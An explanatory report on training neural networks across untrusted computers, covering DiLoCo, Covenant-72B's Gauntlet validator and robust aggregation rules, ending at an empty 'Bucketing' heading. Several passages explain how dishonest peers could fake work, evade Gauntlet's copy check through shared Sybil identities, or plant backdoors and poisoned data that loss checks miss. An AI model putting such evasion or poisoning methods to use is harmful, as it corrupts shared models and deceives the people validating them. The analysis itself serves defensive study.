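# Training neural networks across untrusted computers: checking the work and covering rare conditions

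## How training is shared among machines, and what an untrusted one can do

Decentralized training means training one neural network on many computers in different places, often with different owners. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The largest language models are normally trained in a data centre, on thousands of closely wired chips controlled by one company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, describes two alternatives, in which a large company spreads a training run over several of its own sites or a community pools machines over the internet. Distrust is mainly a problem for the community, because its members have no common employer and may never have met.

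Community runs exist, but they are smaller than company ones. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days in 2021 to finish a run that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months. The Go program KataGo has used volunteers' computers for years, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter language model that strangers trained over ordinary internet links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest models of the day, and had grown roughly twentyfold a year since 2020.

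A peer is an independently owned computer that contributes work to such a run. A validator checks or scores what peers submit.

### One step, and two ways to divide it

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. That number is the loss. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that most quickly raises the loss, so training steps the opposite way:

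new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

If a network has a single parameter, now at 5, and its loss is (parameter − 3)², the gradient is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a language model works the same way, but it adjusts billions of parameters at once, with the loss averaged over a batch of text.

The loss is an average over the examples in a batch, so its gradient is the average of the examples' gradients, and the work is easy to split. In data parallelism, each peer holds a copy of the whole network, computes a gradient on its share of the batch and sends it off. An aggregation rule, the formula that combines the peers' updates, then produces the shared gradient. If the shares are equal and the rule is the mean, which is the simplest choice, the result is the same gradient that a single machine would compute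 on the whole batch. Every copy takes the same step, and the process repeats.

Pipeline parallelism divides the network instead. Each peer holds some of the layers, computes their output (the activations) for the current batch and passes it to the peer with the next layers. The last peer computes the loss, and gradients travel back along the same chain. No peer needs room for the whole network, so gaming cards with little memory can take part. But the peers depend on one another in sequence, and Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, that one failed node can stall the whole pipeline.

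### Slow links and the pseudo-gradient

Inside a data centre the chips update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains for general readers. They can do so because the links are fast. Dong and colleagues give speeds of more than 200 gigabits per second within a cluster, compared with less than 10 for the machines a community can gather. Home connections upload at only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated the effect on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Sending 32 bits per parameter up and down the line would take about eight days for each update. The model needed some 235,000 updates, so plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

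The remedy that most later systems build on is to talk less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, work from Google DeepMind, let each peer train alone for about 500 steps before it sent anything. What it then sent was a pseudo-gradient, the difference between its starting parameters and its parameters after the local steps:

pseudo-gradient = parameters at the start − parameters after H local steps

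The pseudo-gradient is the starting weights minus the ending weights, so it points toward higher loss, as a gradient does. If H, the number of local steps, is 1 and that step is a plain gradient step, the pseudo-gradient is the gradient times the step size, and the method reduces to data parallelism. With H at 500, a central procedure averages the pseudo-gradients and applies them with momentum, so each shared update carries over part of the previous ones. Averaging without momentum did poorly in the group's tests.

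DiLoCo's main experiment trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and required 500 times more communication. A single worker reached 16.23. Giving each worker a different kind of text, sorted by automatic clustering, hardly changed the final perplexity, though one might expect the workers' pseudo-gradients to conflict. This result matters because heterogeneity, the degree to which honest peers' data (and so their updates) differ, makes an honest peer hard to tell from a bad one. But eight workers in one laboratory is a mild test, and Epoch AI, drawing on later scaling experiments, estimates that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of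 1.5.

Streaming DiLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo, sends parameters in fragments while computation continues. It also uses lower-precision numbers, and together these changes cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with plain data parallelism. Google's current version, described in full in the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also lets groups of machines finish at different times. A central synchronizer waits for a minimum number of groups, merges what has arrived and continues. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 198.

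This is impressive engineering against machines that break, but it offers much less protection against machines whose owners cheat. The synchronizer can leave out a broken machine, which sends its results late or not at all. A cheating owner's machine sends a plausible wrong answer on time. The merging formula weights each group by tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken), where a token is a word or a piece of one. The groups report those counts themselves, so a group that claimed twice its true number of tokens would quadruple its raw weight, though nobody inside Google has a reason to do that.

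Pipeline parallelism has also improved on slow links. Doubling the width of a neural network doubles the data that crosses each link but quadruples the computation on either side, so bigger models spend relatively less time waiting. The company Pluralis has also shrunk the activations up to 100-fold and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece with a promotional tone, says that Pluralis followed this in June 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter run on thousands of assorted GPUs.

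### What a peer can do wrong

Computer scientists call a peer Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term is deliberately broad because a validator often cannot tell a malicious peer from one with an overheating graphics card. In practice, there are a handful of behaviors to worry about.

- A peer can skip the work. A pseudo-gradient is a long list of numbers, and random numbers of a believable size cost nothing to make. More subtly, a peer can train for 50 steps and declare 500. If the run pays for contributions, this is the cheapest way to collect.
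- It can copy. Where one peer's update is visible to others before the deadline, a lazy owner can download it, add a little noise and submit it as fresh work.
- It can send a harmful update. The mean is defenceless here. Suppose nine honest peers report +1 for some parameter and a tenth reports −19. The mean is −1, and the shared network moves just as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one.
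- It can train on poisoned data, meaning examples that somebody has altered to teach the network something false or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The peer may carry out every step faithfully, and its owner may not know that anything is amiss.
- One owner can pose as many peers to gain influence or reward, which is called a Sybil attack. Ninety invented peers beside ten real ones hold 90% of any vote and 90% of any unweighted average. With copying, they can also draw ninety payments for one peer's work.

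The way training is divided among machines affects how misbehaviour can be detected. In data parallelism, peers hold the same network, so a validator can compare their updates. A peer's neighbours in pipeline parallelism hold different layers, so their outputs can't be compared in this way, and a corrupted activation passes into everything computed after it.

Epoch AI counts trust among the three added difficulties of training over the internet and expects that it will not prevent large runs. However, the engineering it cites in support deals with machines that differ in speed and drop out. The article gives no argument about dishonest participants, so its optimism about them should not carry much weight.

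### Fixing the evidence in advance

To check a peer's work, a validator needs evidence the peer cannot alter after learning what the validator will inspect. The usual tool is a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes data or parameters so that nobody can later change them unnoticed.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed number of bits, 256 in the case of SHA-256. The same file always gives the same bits, changing a single character gives very different ones, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 result. CrowdGPT, an open language-model project, publishes a SHA-256 value beside each file of parameters so that anyone who downloads the file can hash it and compare the result with the published value.

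To make a commitment, a peer does this before the check instead of after a download:

1. It hashes its data or its parameters, together with a random number if outsiders might otherwise guess the contents and test their guess.
2. It publishes the hash.
3. The validator then chooses what to inspect.
4. The peer hands over the original (and the random number), and the validator hashes it again. If the result differs from the published value, the peer has swapped something.

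For a long run, the peer can hash each saved state, then hash those hashes together in pairs, repeating until one value remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the peer can reveal one saved state and prove that it belonged to the original set without handing over the rest.

A hash commitment only prevents a peer from later substituting different parameters or data. The peer can still commit to forged parameters or a poisoned dataset, and the hash will match.

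### Three separate questions

Training on untrusted computers therefore raises the questions of whether the peers did the declared computation, whether the data was sound, and whether the training covered the rare and hostile conditions that the system will meet.

A peer can do its computation correctly and still train a bad model. For example, it could run all 500 declared steps without error on road photographs that were all taken in sunshine and have stop signs labelled as speed limits. Checking the computation would reveal neither the false labels nor the lack of snow. Correcting the labels would still leave the network with no examples of snow.

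Missing snow is the least visible of these failures, because the standard way of scoring a model hides it. The loss is an average, so each condition counts in proportion to its frequency:

contribution to the average loss = frequency × loss on that condition

If a condition makes up one in a million predictions and has a loss of 10, it adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. A loss of 10 is very poor for a language model, since it means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so DiLoCo's perplexity of 15.02 corresponds to an average loss of about 2.71. Reducing the loss on the rare condition to zero would lower that perplexity by about 0.00015, too little to show at two decimal places.

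Training can also make the model worse on the rare condition. Suppose a change to the parameters lowers the loss everywhere else by 0.00002 but raises the loss on the rare condition from 10 to 20. The average loss still falls, so training will make the change.

Benign conditions are the common, non-hostile inputs that make up most training data. Overtraining on them means optimising for them so heavily that average scores rise while behaviour on rare or hostile inputs stays poor or gets worse. Hostile inputs can be common in use even if they are rare in the training data, because an attacker who finds an input that breaks the system can send it every time, whereas the frequency of a natural condition such as snow depends on the weather.

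Machine-learning researchers more often use "overtraining" to mean training a small model on far more tokens than would make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. A common rule of thumb puts that optimum near 20 tokens per parameter. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) describes two-billion-parameter models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 700 per parameter. Douillard and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call their own setting overtrained. Developers overtrain on purpose because a small model takes less computation to run afterwards. A high number of tokens per parameter doesn't show whether the training data covers rare conditions.

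### How often a sample misses

How much data, or how many checks, would it take to run into something rare? If a condition has frequency p, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of including the condition. It takes about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million to have a 95% chance. One example is also far from enough for a model to learn to handle the condition.

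The same formula gives the chance that random spot checks will miss a peer's faked work. If a peer faked half its steps, a validator that reran ten at random would miss the fraud only about 0.1% of the time. If it faked one step in a hundred, 100 checks would miss it 37% of the time and 300 checks about 5%. If it altered a single step in a million, 1,000 checks would almost certainly miss it. Random checking is therefore likely to catch owners who skip work to save electricity, but not one who needs only a single bad step.

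Both uses require the draws to be independent of what they are meant to find. This is why, in spot checks, the peer must commit to its work before the validator chooses what to check. For training data, p must be the frequency in the source the peers draw from, which may differ from the frequency in the world. If ten thousand peers all draw from the same sunny photographs, p for snow is zero, so the chance of missing snow, (1 − 0)ⁿ, is 1 however large n is.

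## Covenant-72B: scoring strangers' updates by their effect on the loss

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72.7 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI trained with the help of anonymous strangers. Anyone with the right hardware could join without approval. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency (TAO), paid participants for accepted work. Payment attracts people who want to earn it without doing useful work, so the run used a scoring system called Gauntlet to separate useful updates from worthless ones in every round.

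In Gauntlet, a validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls. It does not check whether the peer did the declared computation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Gauntlet, describes this as an advantage, because a check for exact computation would not allow a peer to train on more data than required or find better settings. But it also means that the defence can be no more reliable than the loss measurement.

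### One round of training

All peers start a round with the same parameters. Each has at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs and has already downloaded its share of the training text. Eight B200s make an expensive server, so the contributors were not hobbyists with gaming cards, although *The Bittensor Schism*, an article from the Bittensor community outlet TAO Daily, describes them as using commodity GPUs and home internet connections.

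The peer trains alone for 30 steps, on about 393,000 tokens per step. At 32 bits per parameter, the resulting pseudo-gradient would be a file of 291 gigabytes. The peer shrinks it with SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed from DiLoCo. SparseLoCo divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

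before: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits per chunk

after: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits per chunk

The compression ratio is just over 146, which reduces the file to about 2 gigabytes. The peer keeps whatever it didn't send, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This method, called error feedback, lets a small change that recurs over many rounds build up until it is large enough to send.

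Covenant-72B's peers sent about 1.6% of the values in each update. Sarfi and colleagues tested percentages above and below this on models with 512 million parameters, using eight workers. Sending about 3% of the values gave a final loss of 2.70, and sending 0.78% gave 2.79. DiLoCo, which sends all the values, reached 2.76, and ordinary data parallelism reached 2.69. All the workers had similar data, so the experiments don't show how the compression affects a peer whose text is unusual.

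The peer then uploads its file to cloud storage that the validator and the other peers can read. The validator scores a sample of the submissions and publishes a list of at most 20 peers. Everyone downloads those peers' updates, averages them and subtracts the average from the parameters they started the round with, so all the copies match again. The run had 6,190 of these rounds.

*Covenant-72B*, the run's technical report, gives 20 minutes of computation and an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, so peers spent 94.5% of the time computing. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet by the company Prime Intellect, the figure was about 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

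The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the same report's link speeds of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading 19 other peers' files at 500 megabits per second would take around ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, but the links would then be eight times faster than stated, well beyond an ordinary home connection.

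### What the validator checks

The main check gives an update a loss score:

loss score = loss before the update − loss after a scaled-down copy of the update

The validator measures both losses on the same small batch of training text. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. Random numbers would score about zero or below, and a reversed pseudo-gradient below zero, so the check is meant to catch faked work and crude sabotage. The validator scales the update down because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and Lidin and colleagues found that large steps made the rankings inconsistent.

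A copied update passes this test, since it lowers the loss as much as the original did. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text in every round and compares the update's loss score on that text with its score on randomly chosen text. An honest peer has trained on its assigned text, so its update usually lowers the loss more on that text. A copied update was trained on another peer's text, so it should score better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time. The validator records +1 when an update scores better on the assigned text and −1 when it scores worse, and keeps a running average. This average will settle near 0.6 for an honest peer whose updates score better on the assigned text 80% of the time, and near zero for a copier.

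Lidin and colleagues also intend this check to stop one owner from registering several peers and sending the same update through all of them. It probably stops only the simplest version of this Sybil attack. The running average records whether an update did better on its assigned text than on random text, but not by how much. An owner could therefore train a single update on the texts assigned to two of its peers and submit it through both with a little added noise. Each submission would still tend to do better on its own assigned text than on random text.

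Raw loss scores jump around from one round to the next, even for a peer that does the same thing every time, and the validator has time to score only a few peers per round (five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run for which the group built Gauntlet). So the validator ranks the peers it has just scored and feeds their order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works somewhat like a chess rating. A lucky round moves a rating only a little. A peer that habitually does 10 of its 30 steps should drift down the table. The two measures then combine:

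peer score = OpenSkill rating × running average from the assigned text

A copier with an excellent rating still ends up with a score close to zero.

The validator runs quick checks on a larger group of peers without measuring the loss. It checks that each update arrived within the time window and in the right format, and that the peer is training the current version of the model. To check the version, each peer sends two parameters from every tensor (a block of the network's parameters), and the validator compares them with its own. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, a peer failed if its values were more than about three updates out of step. Each failed check multiplied the peer's running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row would cut it by about three-quarters. These checks catch broken or lagging machines, and peers that submit late, perhaps because they were waiting to copy another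 peer.

Finally, Covenant-72B rescales the updates before averaging them, using the median of their norms (overall lengths). This is meant to stop a peer from swamping the others by multiplying its update by a huge number. In the earlier example of nine peers at +1 and one at −19, shrinking the outlier to the median length turns it into −1 and raises the mean from −1 to 0.8, so the attacker slows the step but can't reverse it. Rescaling doesn't correct an update's direction, though other aggregation rules try to deal with that problem.

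### Who took part, and how good the model was

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The cap was 20, so the validator seems to have rejected updates even when it had room for more. *Covenant-72B* attributes the rejections to failed checks and low-quality updates, but does not separate cheats from faulty machines. The 94.5% utilisation figure does not account for the work spent on unused updates. If every active peer computed for the full 20 minutes, only about 65% of their combined time contributed to the model.

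At least 70 different peer identities contributed over the whole run. The report treats 70 as a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent owners.

The finished model is respectable by the standards of 2023. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on four common tests, without being shown worked examples. K2 is an openly documented model with 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2-70B is Meta's model from 2023. Their developers trained both in conventional clusters.

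| | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 10B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 67.1 | 32.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 80.6 | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

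INTELLECT-1 is a seventh of the size, so beating it proves little about Gauntlet. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B are closer in size, but their data and training recipes differ, and the report calls the comparison "not fully controlled". Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, behind both models, before a final phase of training on selected instructions, code, mathematics and other text. That phase used 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3% of the total, and raised the score to 67.1. The lead on MMLU therefore comes more from the organisers' choice of data for the final phase than from how they divided up the training.

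A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* puts the biggest decentralized runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. That implies roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4. The gap to today's largest runs is probably wider, since Grok 4 is no longer new. In *ImportAI 449*, his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the roughly 160 chips used for Covenant-72B with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for a frontier model. He thought the technology was important to follow but described the model as a little old-fashioned for 2026.

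### What a small batch of web text misses

Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages. The validator measured loss on small samples of the training data. A sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of including the one-in-a-million condition from the earlier example. Even if the condition appears once, an update that doubles the loss on it from 10 to 20 scores 0.0019 instead of 0.002. That difference is too small for a validator to detect, given the noise that Lidin and colleagues describe.

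An update can therefore make the model worse on rare inputs and still receive a full score. A backdoor is an extreme case, because an attacker can design it to leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

Another problem is that Gauntlet gives every peer, even an honest one, a reason to overtrain on benign conditions. A peer's owner might have a good collection of text in a language that DCLM barely covers. Gauntlet lets the peer add this text to its assigned data, but the validator pays for lower loss on DCLM. Time spent on the rare language will probably bring the peer a lower rating, less money and perhaps exclusion from the average. If the peer trains on the rare text instead of its assigned text, it will look like a copier. Gauntlet was built for peers with similar data, and Lidin and colleagues rely on that similarity when they argue that honest updates should have similar norms.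 The design is reasonable within those limits.

Peers in the 1.2-billion-parameter run may have chased the score. During the first half, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of peers. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants were processing extra data or tuning their settings for immediate gains. By the end, the two models were almost level, at 51.0 each on HellaSwag and 59.2 against 58.9 on ARC-Easy. The peers may have used as many as 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional run. This is weak evidence because the two runs also used different optimizers, but one would expect this pattern if people were paid each round for that round's improvement.

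The organisers prepared and hosted the training text themselves, which makes it hard for a peer to corrupt the shared copy. A peer can still mix other data into its own training. It makes no commitment to the data it used, and a small amount of poisoned text alongside the assigned text would barely change the loss scores.

### Open participation is not an attack test

Paid strangers helped train Covenant-72B for thousands of rounds, and the resulting model performed well. They had a financial reason to submit junk updates, and if many of those had reached the average, the loss would have been noticeably higher. The run is therefore decent evidence that little of the freeloaders' junk got into the average.

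Nobody knows whether a capable attacker ever tried to sabotage the run. Its good benchmark scores are much weaker evidence against sabotage, because one would expect them whether nobody attacked the run or somebody competently planted a backdoor. Telling these cases apart takes a controlled test in which researchers insert attackers of known strength and measure the damage, and *Covenant-72B* reports no such test.

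The Gauntlet paper includes controlled simulations, but none has an attacker. Lidin and colleagues compared an ordinary peer, which trained on 400,000 tokens per round, with one that trained on 800,000 and one that had paused for three rounds and fallen out of step. The rating quickly ranked the peer that trained on more data first and the lagging peer last, which is useful evidence that it can detect differences in effort and synchronisation. Lidin and colleagues also write that giving every update the same norm greatly reduced the harm from Byzantine peers in practice, but they give no measurements.

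The Covenant-72B paper acknowledges two remaining risks. A peer may misbehave in a way that the scores don't detect, or it may earn a good rating and then send one bad update before the validator can react. If the validator for Covenant-72B scored five peers per round, as in the earlier run, each of the 24.4 peers active on average had about a four-in-five chance of escaping the loss check in any given round. The quick checks would not catch a bad update that escaped it, because they don't measure an update's effect on the model. Rescaling limits the damage from one such update, but it does less against an owner with several well-rated peers that all send bad updates in the same round.

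### Who ran the validator, and the break with Bittensor

All of this assumes an honest validator, because whoever runs it decides which strangers contribute to the model and which of them get paid. *Covenant-72B* refers to "a validator" without naming the operator. In the earlier run, which Lidin and colleagues describe in more detail, several validators put up TAO as a deposit that they could lose for misconduct, and Bittensor combined their scores to set the payments. But the validator with the largest deposit supplied both the official copies of the model and the list of peers to include. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and say that later versions could divide up the job.

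Anyone could contribute to the run, but the few people organising it at Covenant AI had other kinds of control as well. They chose the data, held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps when fewer peers joined than planned, and cut the size of the shared update when progress stalled.

A dispute over control of Bittensor, the underlying network, became public in April 2026, after the model was finished. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the three people who approve changes to the network. (Dare and Steeves are both co-authors of the Gauntlet paper.) Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off new tokens to Covenant AI's projects, taken away the company's power to moderate its own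 channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and timed token sales to apply pressure.

Steeves replied the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings in the three projects because they were no longer running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

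Dare's own conduct also drew criticism. TAO Daily reported that he sold project tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement. It also quoted another project owner, who said that Steeves had built the first version of the project behind Covenant-72B and given it to Dare for free. TAO's price fell 15% in two hours. The German outlet BTC-Echo noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations.

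Steeves accepts that his sales changed how many new tokens went to Covenant AI's projects, since every purchase or sale of a project's tokens on Bittensor does that. He calls the sales ordinary trading, while Dare calls them punishment. Either way, one large holder could shift the rewards Gauntlet depends on without touching the validator. The dispute gives no reason to think that anyone tampered with Covenant-72B, but it matters for future runs of this kind because Gauntlet keeps peers honest by paying them, and the value of that pay can drop by 15% in an evening.

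## Robust averaging: rules that discard attackers and honest peers with unusual data

Gauntlet tests updates on the model before averaging them. Most academic work on Byzantine peers instead changes the average itself, using formulas called robust aggregation rules, so that a few bad updates can't move it far. These rules need only the updates, not test data, and they limit the influence of any update that lies far from the others. They therefore also limit how much the model can learn from honest peers with unusual data, whose updates are far from the rest too.

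### How one peer can choose the average

In the earlier example, one attacker among ten peers reversed the mean, and it could have picked any other result just as easily. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine peer can force any weighted average to any value, as long as its own weight isn't zero. It sends

attacker's update = (target − weighted sum of the other updates) ÷ attacker's weight

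If nine honest peers and one attacker have equal weight and the honest peers all send +1, the attacker can make the mean −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59) ÷ 10 = −5. It can do this for every parameter at once, but it needs to know or guess what the others will send. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows. Covenant-72B rescaled updates to their median length, which limits the size of an attacker's update.

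### Krum, the median and centred clipping

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire. It selects one peer's update and discards the rest. If the server, the machine that combines the updates, expects up to f attackers among n peers, it gives each update a score:

Krum score = sum of squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates

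Krum selects the update with the lowest score. The score counts only the nearest updates because otherwise two attackers could work together. One would send an enormous update that dragged the centre of the whole group far away, and the other would send an update at that centre, which Krum would then select. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so ten peers can tolerate three attackers. It also assumes that all honest peers draw their data from the same source.

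The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. It sorts the peers' values and takes the middle one:

combined value of parameter k = median of the n peers' values for parameter k

The same experiments include two closely related rules. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

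Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, keeps every update but limits how far each one can pull. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and chooses a radius τ:

new v = v + (1/n) × sum over peers of (update − v) × min(1, τ ÷ distance from v to the update)

An update within the radius τ counts in full, while one farther away keeps its direction but counts as if it were exactly τ away. With 25 peers, an attacker can move the result by at most τ/25 in one pass, however large its update.

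### The same ten numbers in two situations

Suppose eight of ten peers send +1 for some parameter and two send −4. The mean is (8 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0, and the median is +1. Krum, set for two attackers, scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. The six nearest neighbours of a +1 update are identical to it, so it scores 0. A −4 update has one identical neighbour and five at a distance of 5, so it scores 5 × 25 = 125. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is +1.

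If the two peers are attackers, the honest average is +1. The median and Krum both return that value, but with the mean, the two attackers stop training on this parameter.

But the two could be honest peers that hold the run's only photographs of snow. The true average is then 0, so a small change to the parameter would leave the average loss about the same. Using the median still changes the parameter, and the step raises each snow peer's loss by about four times as much as it lowers the loss of each of the other eight peers.

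No formula can be right in both situations, because it receives the same ten numbers each time. An answer of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5 in both. With centred clipping, the answer depends on the radius. Starting from v = 0 with a radius of 1, it gives 0.6, and repeating the calculation brings it to 0.75. With a radius of 4, it gives 0, the same as the mean. The radius therefore determines how much influence outliers have, and it has to be chosen before anyone knows whether they come from attackers or honest peers.

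A proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) puts a price on preparing for attackers who never come. It covers rules that must return the majority's value exactly whenever everyone outside a suspected minority agrees. If such a rule allows for f attackers and there are none, its squared error can reach at least

f ÷ (n − f) × variance of the honest updates

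For ten peers and f = 2, that is a quarter of the variance. The variance of the ten numbers is 4, so the squared error is 1, which equals the median's error in the snow case. Allowing for four attackers raises the fraction to two-thirds.

### Failures with nobody attacking

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that this happens in real training. Twenty honest peers trained a small network together on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each digit made rarer than the one before. When every peer had a similar mix of digits, all the rules scored at least 97.7%. When peers held different digits, Krum and both kinds of median scored well below the plain mean.

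The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the digits split unevenly among the peers. The mimic attack and bucketing are explained below.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
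| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a network that has learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. It can score this high only because those digits also make up most of the test set. With equal numbers of all ten digits, a network that recognised only three would score about 30%.

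Gradients computed on the same digit are similar, so those from the common digits form a tight cluster, and rules that look for the middle find it there. The same group's *Learning from History* reports this effect even without differences between peers' data, in a test where 16 peers all drew from the same data, one image at a time. Half the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another. Krum and the two medians reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of those two digits. Larger batches solve the problem when every peer has the same mix of digits, because each batch then contains several, but they don't help when a peer has only one digit to draw from.

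The mimic attack exploits the same weakness on data with equal numbers of each digit. Five of 25 peers copy the update of one honest peer, so six identical updates arrive in every round. Each copy is a genuine update, so inspecting it reveals nothing wrong. Krum, which selects an update close to its neighbours, drops to 37% accuracy. The mean does better than every robust rule in this test, because copying only raises one honest peer's weight to 6/25.

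The mean is also robust when attackers can only falsify labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the mean's error in this case is within a constant factor of the best achievable when peers' data differ enough. A peer that computes a real gradient on false labels can't choose its update freely, so it can't carry out the −59 trick.

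### Which hospitals lose their influence

Digits that researchers have sorted by hand are an extreme test. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a single-author preprint, used medical records and images that were already divided among real institutions. The median-type rules and centred clipping discounted institutions for having unusual data, whatever their size. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, they discounted the Swiss hospital, which supplied only 6% of the training data. On cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres, they tended to discount the larger institutions.

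Weighting each hospital by how much data it has creates a different problem. One skin centre held 53.4% of the images, so it alone decided the weighted median, and the rule failed if that centre attacked.

Malkani also compared each attack with an otherwise identical run without the attacking hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked and the rules ignored size, losing its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and its harmful updates lowered it by another 2.3 to 3.8. The rules had blocked most of the attack, but wrongly excluding such a centre would reduce accuracy more than the part of the attack that got through. The models were linear, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large networks.

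*FUSE* (2026) counts the honest updates rejected in a system that gives extra weight to peers with high losses. An existing filter that screens updates by length rejected 22% to 36% of the submissions from the honest peers with the highest losses, and up to 92% under the worst attack. It caught 61% to 69% of the Byzantine submissions. The paper's own filter rejected less than 10% of those honest submissions and at least 86% of the Byzantine ones. The method is new and its developers chose the attacks, but the results suggest that some rules discard far more honest work than necessary.

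### Bucketing

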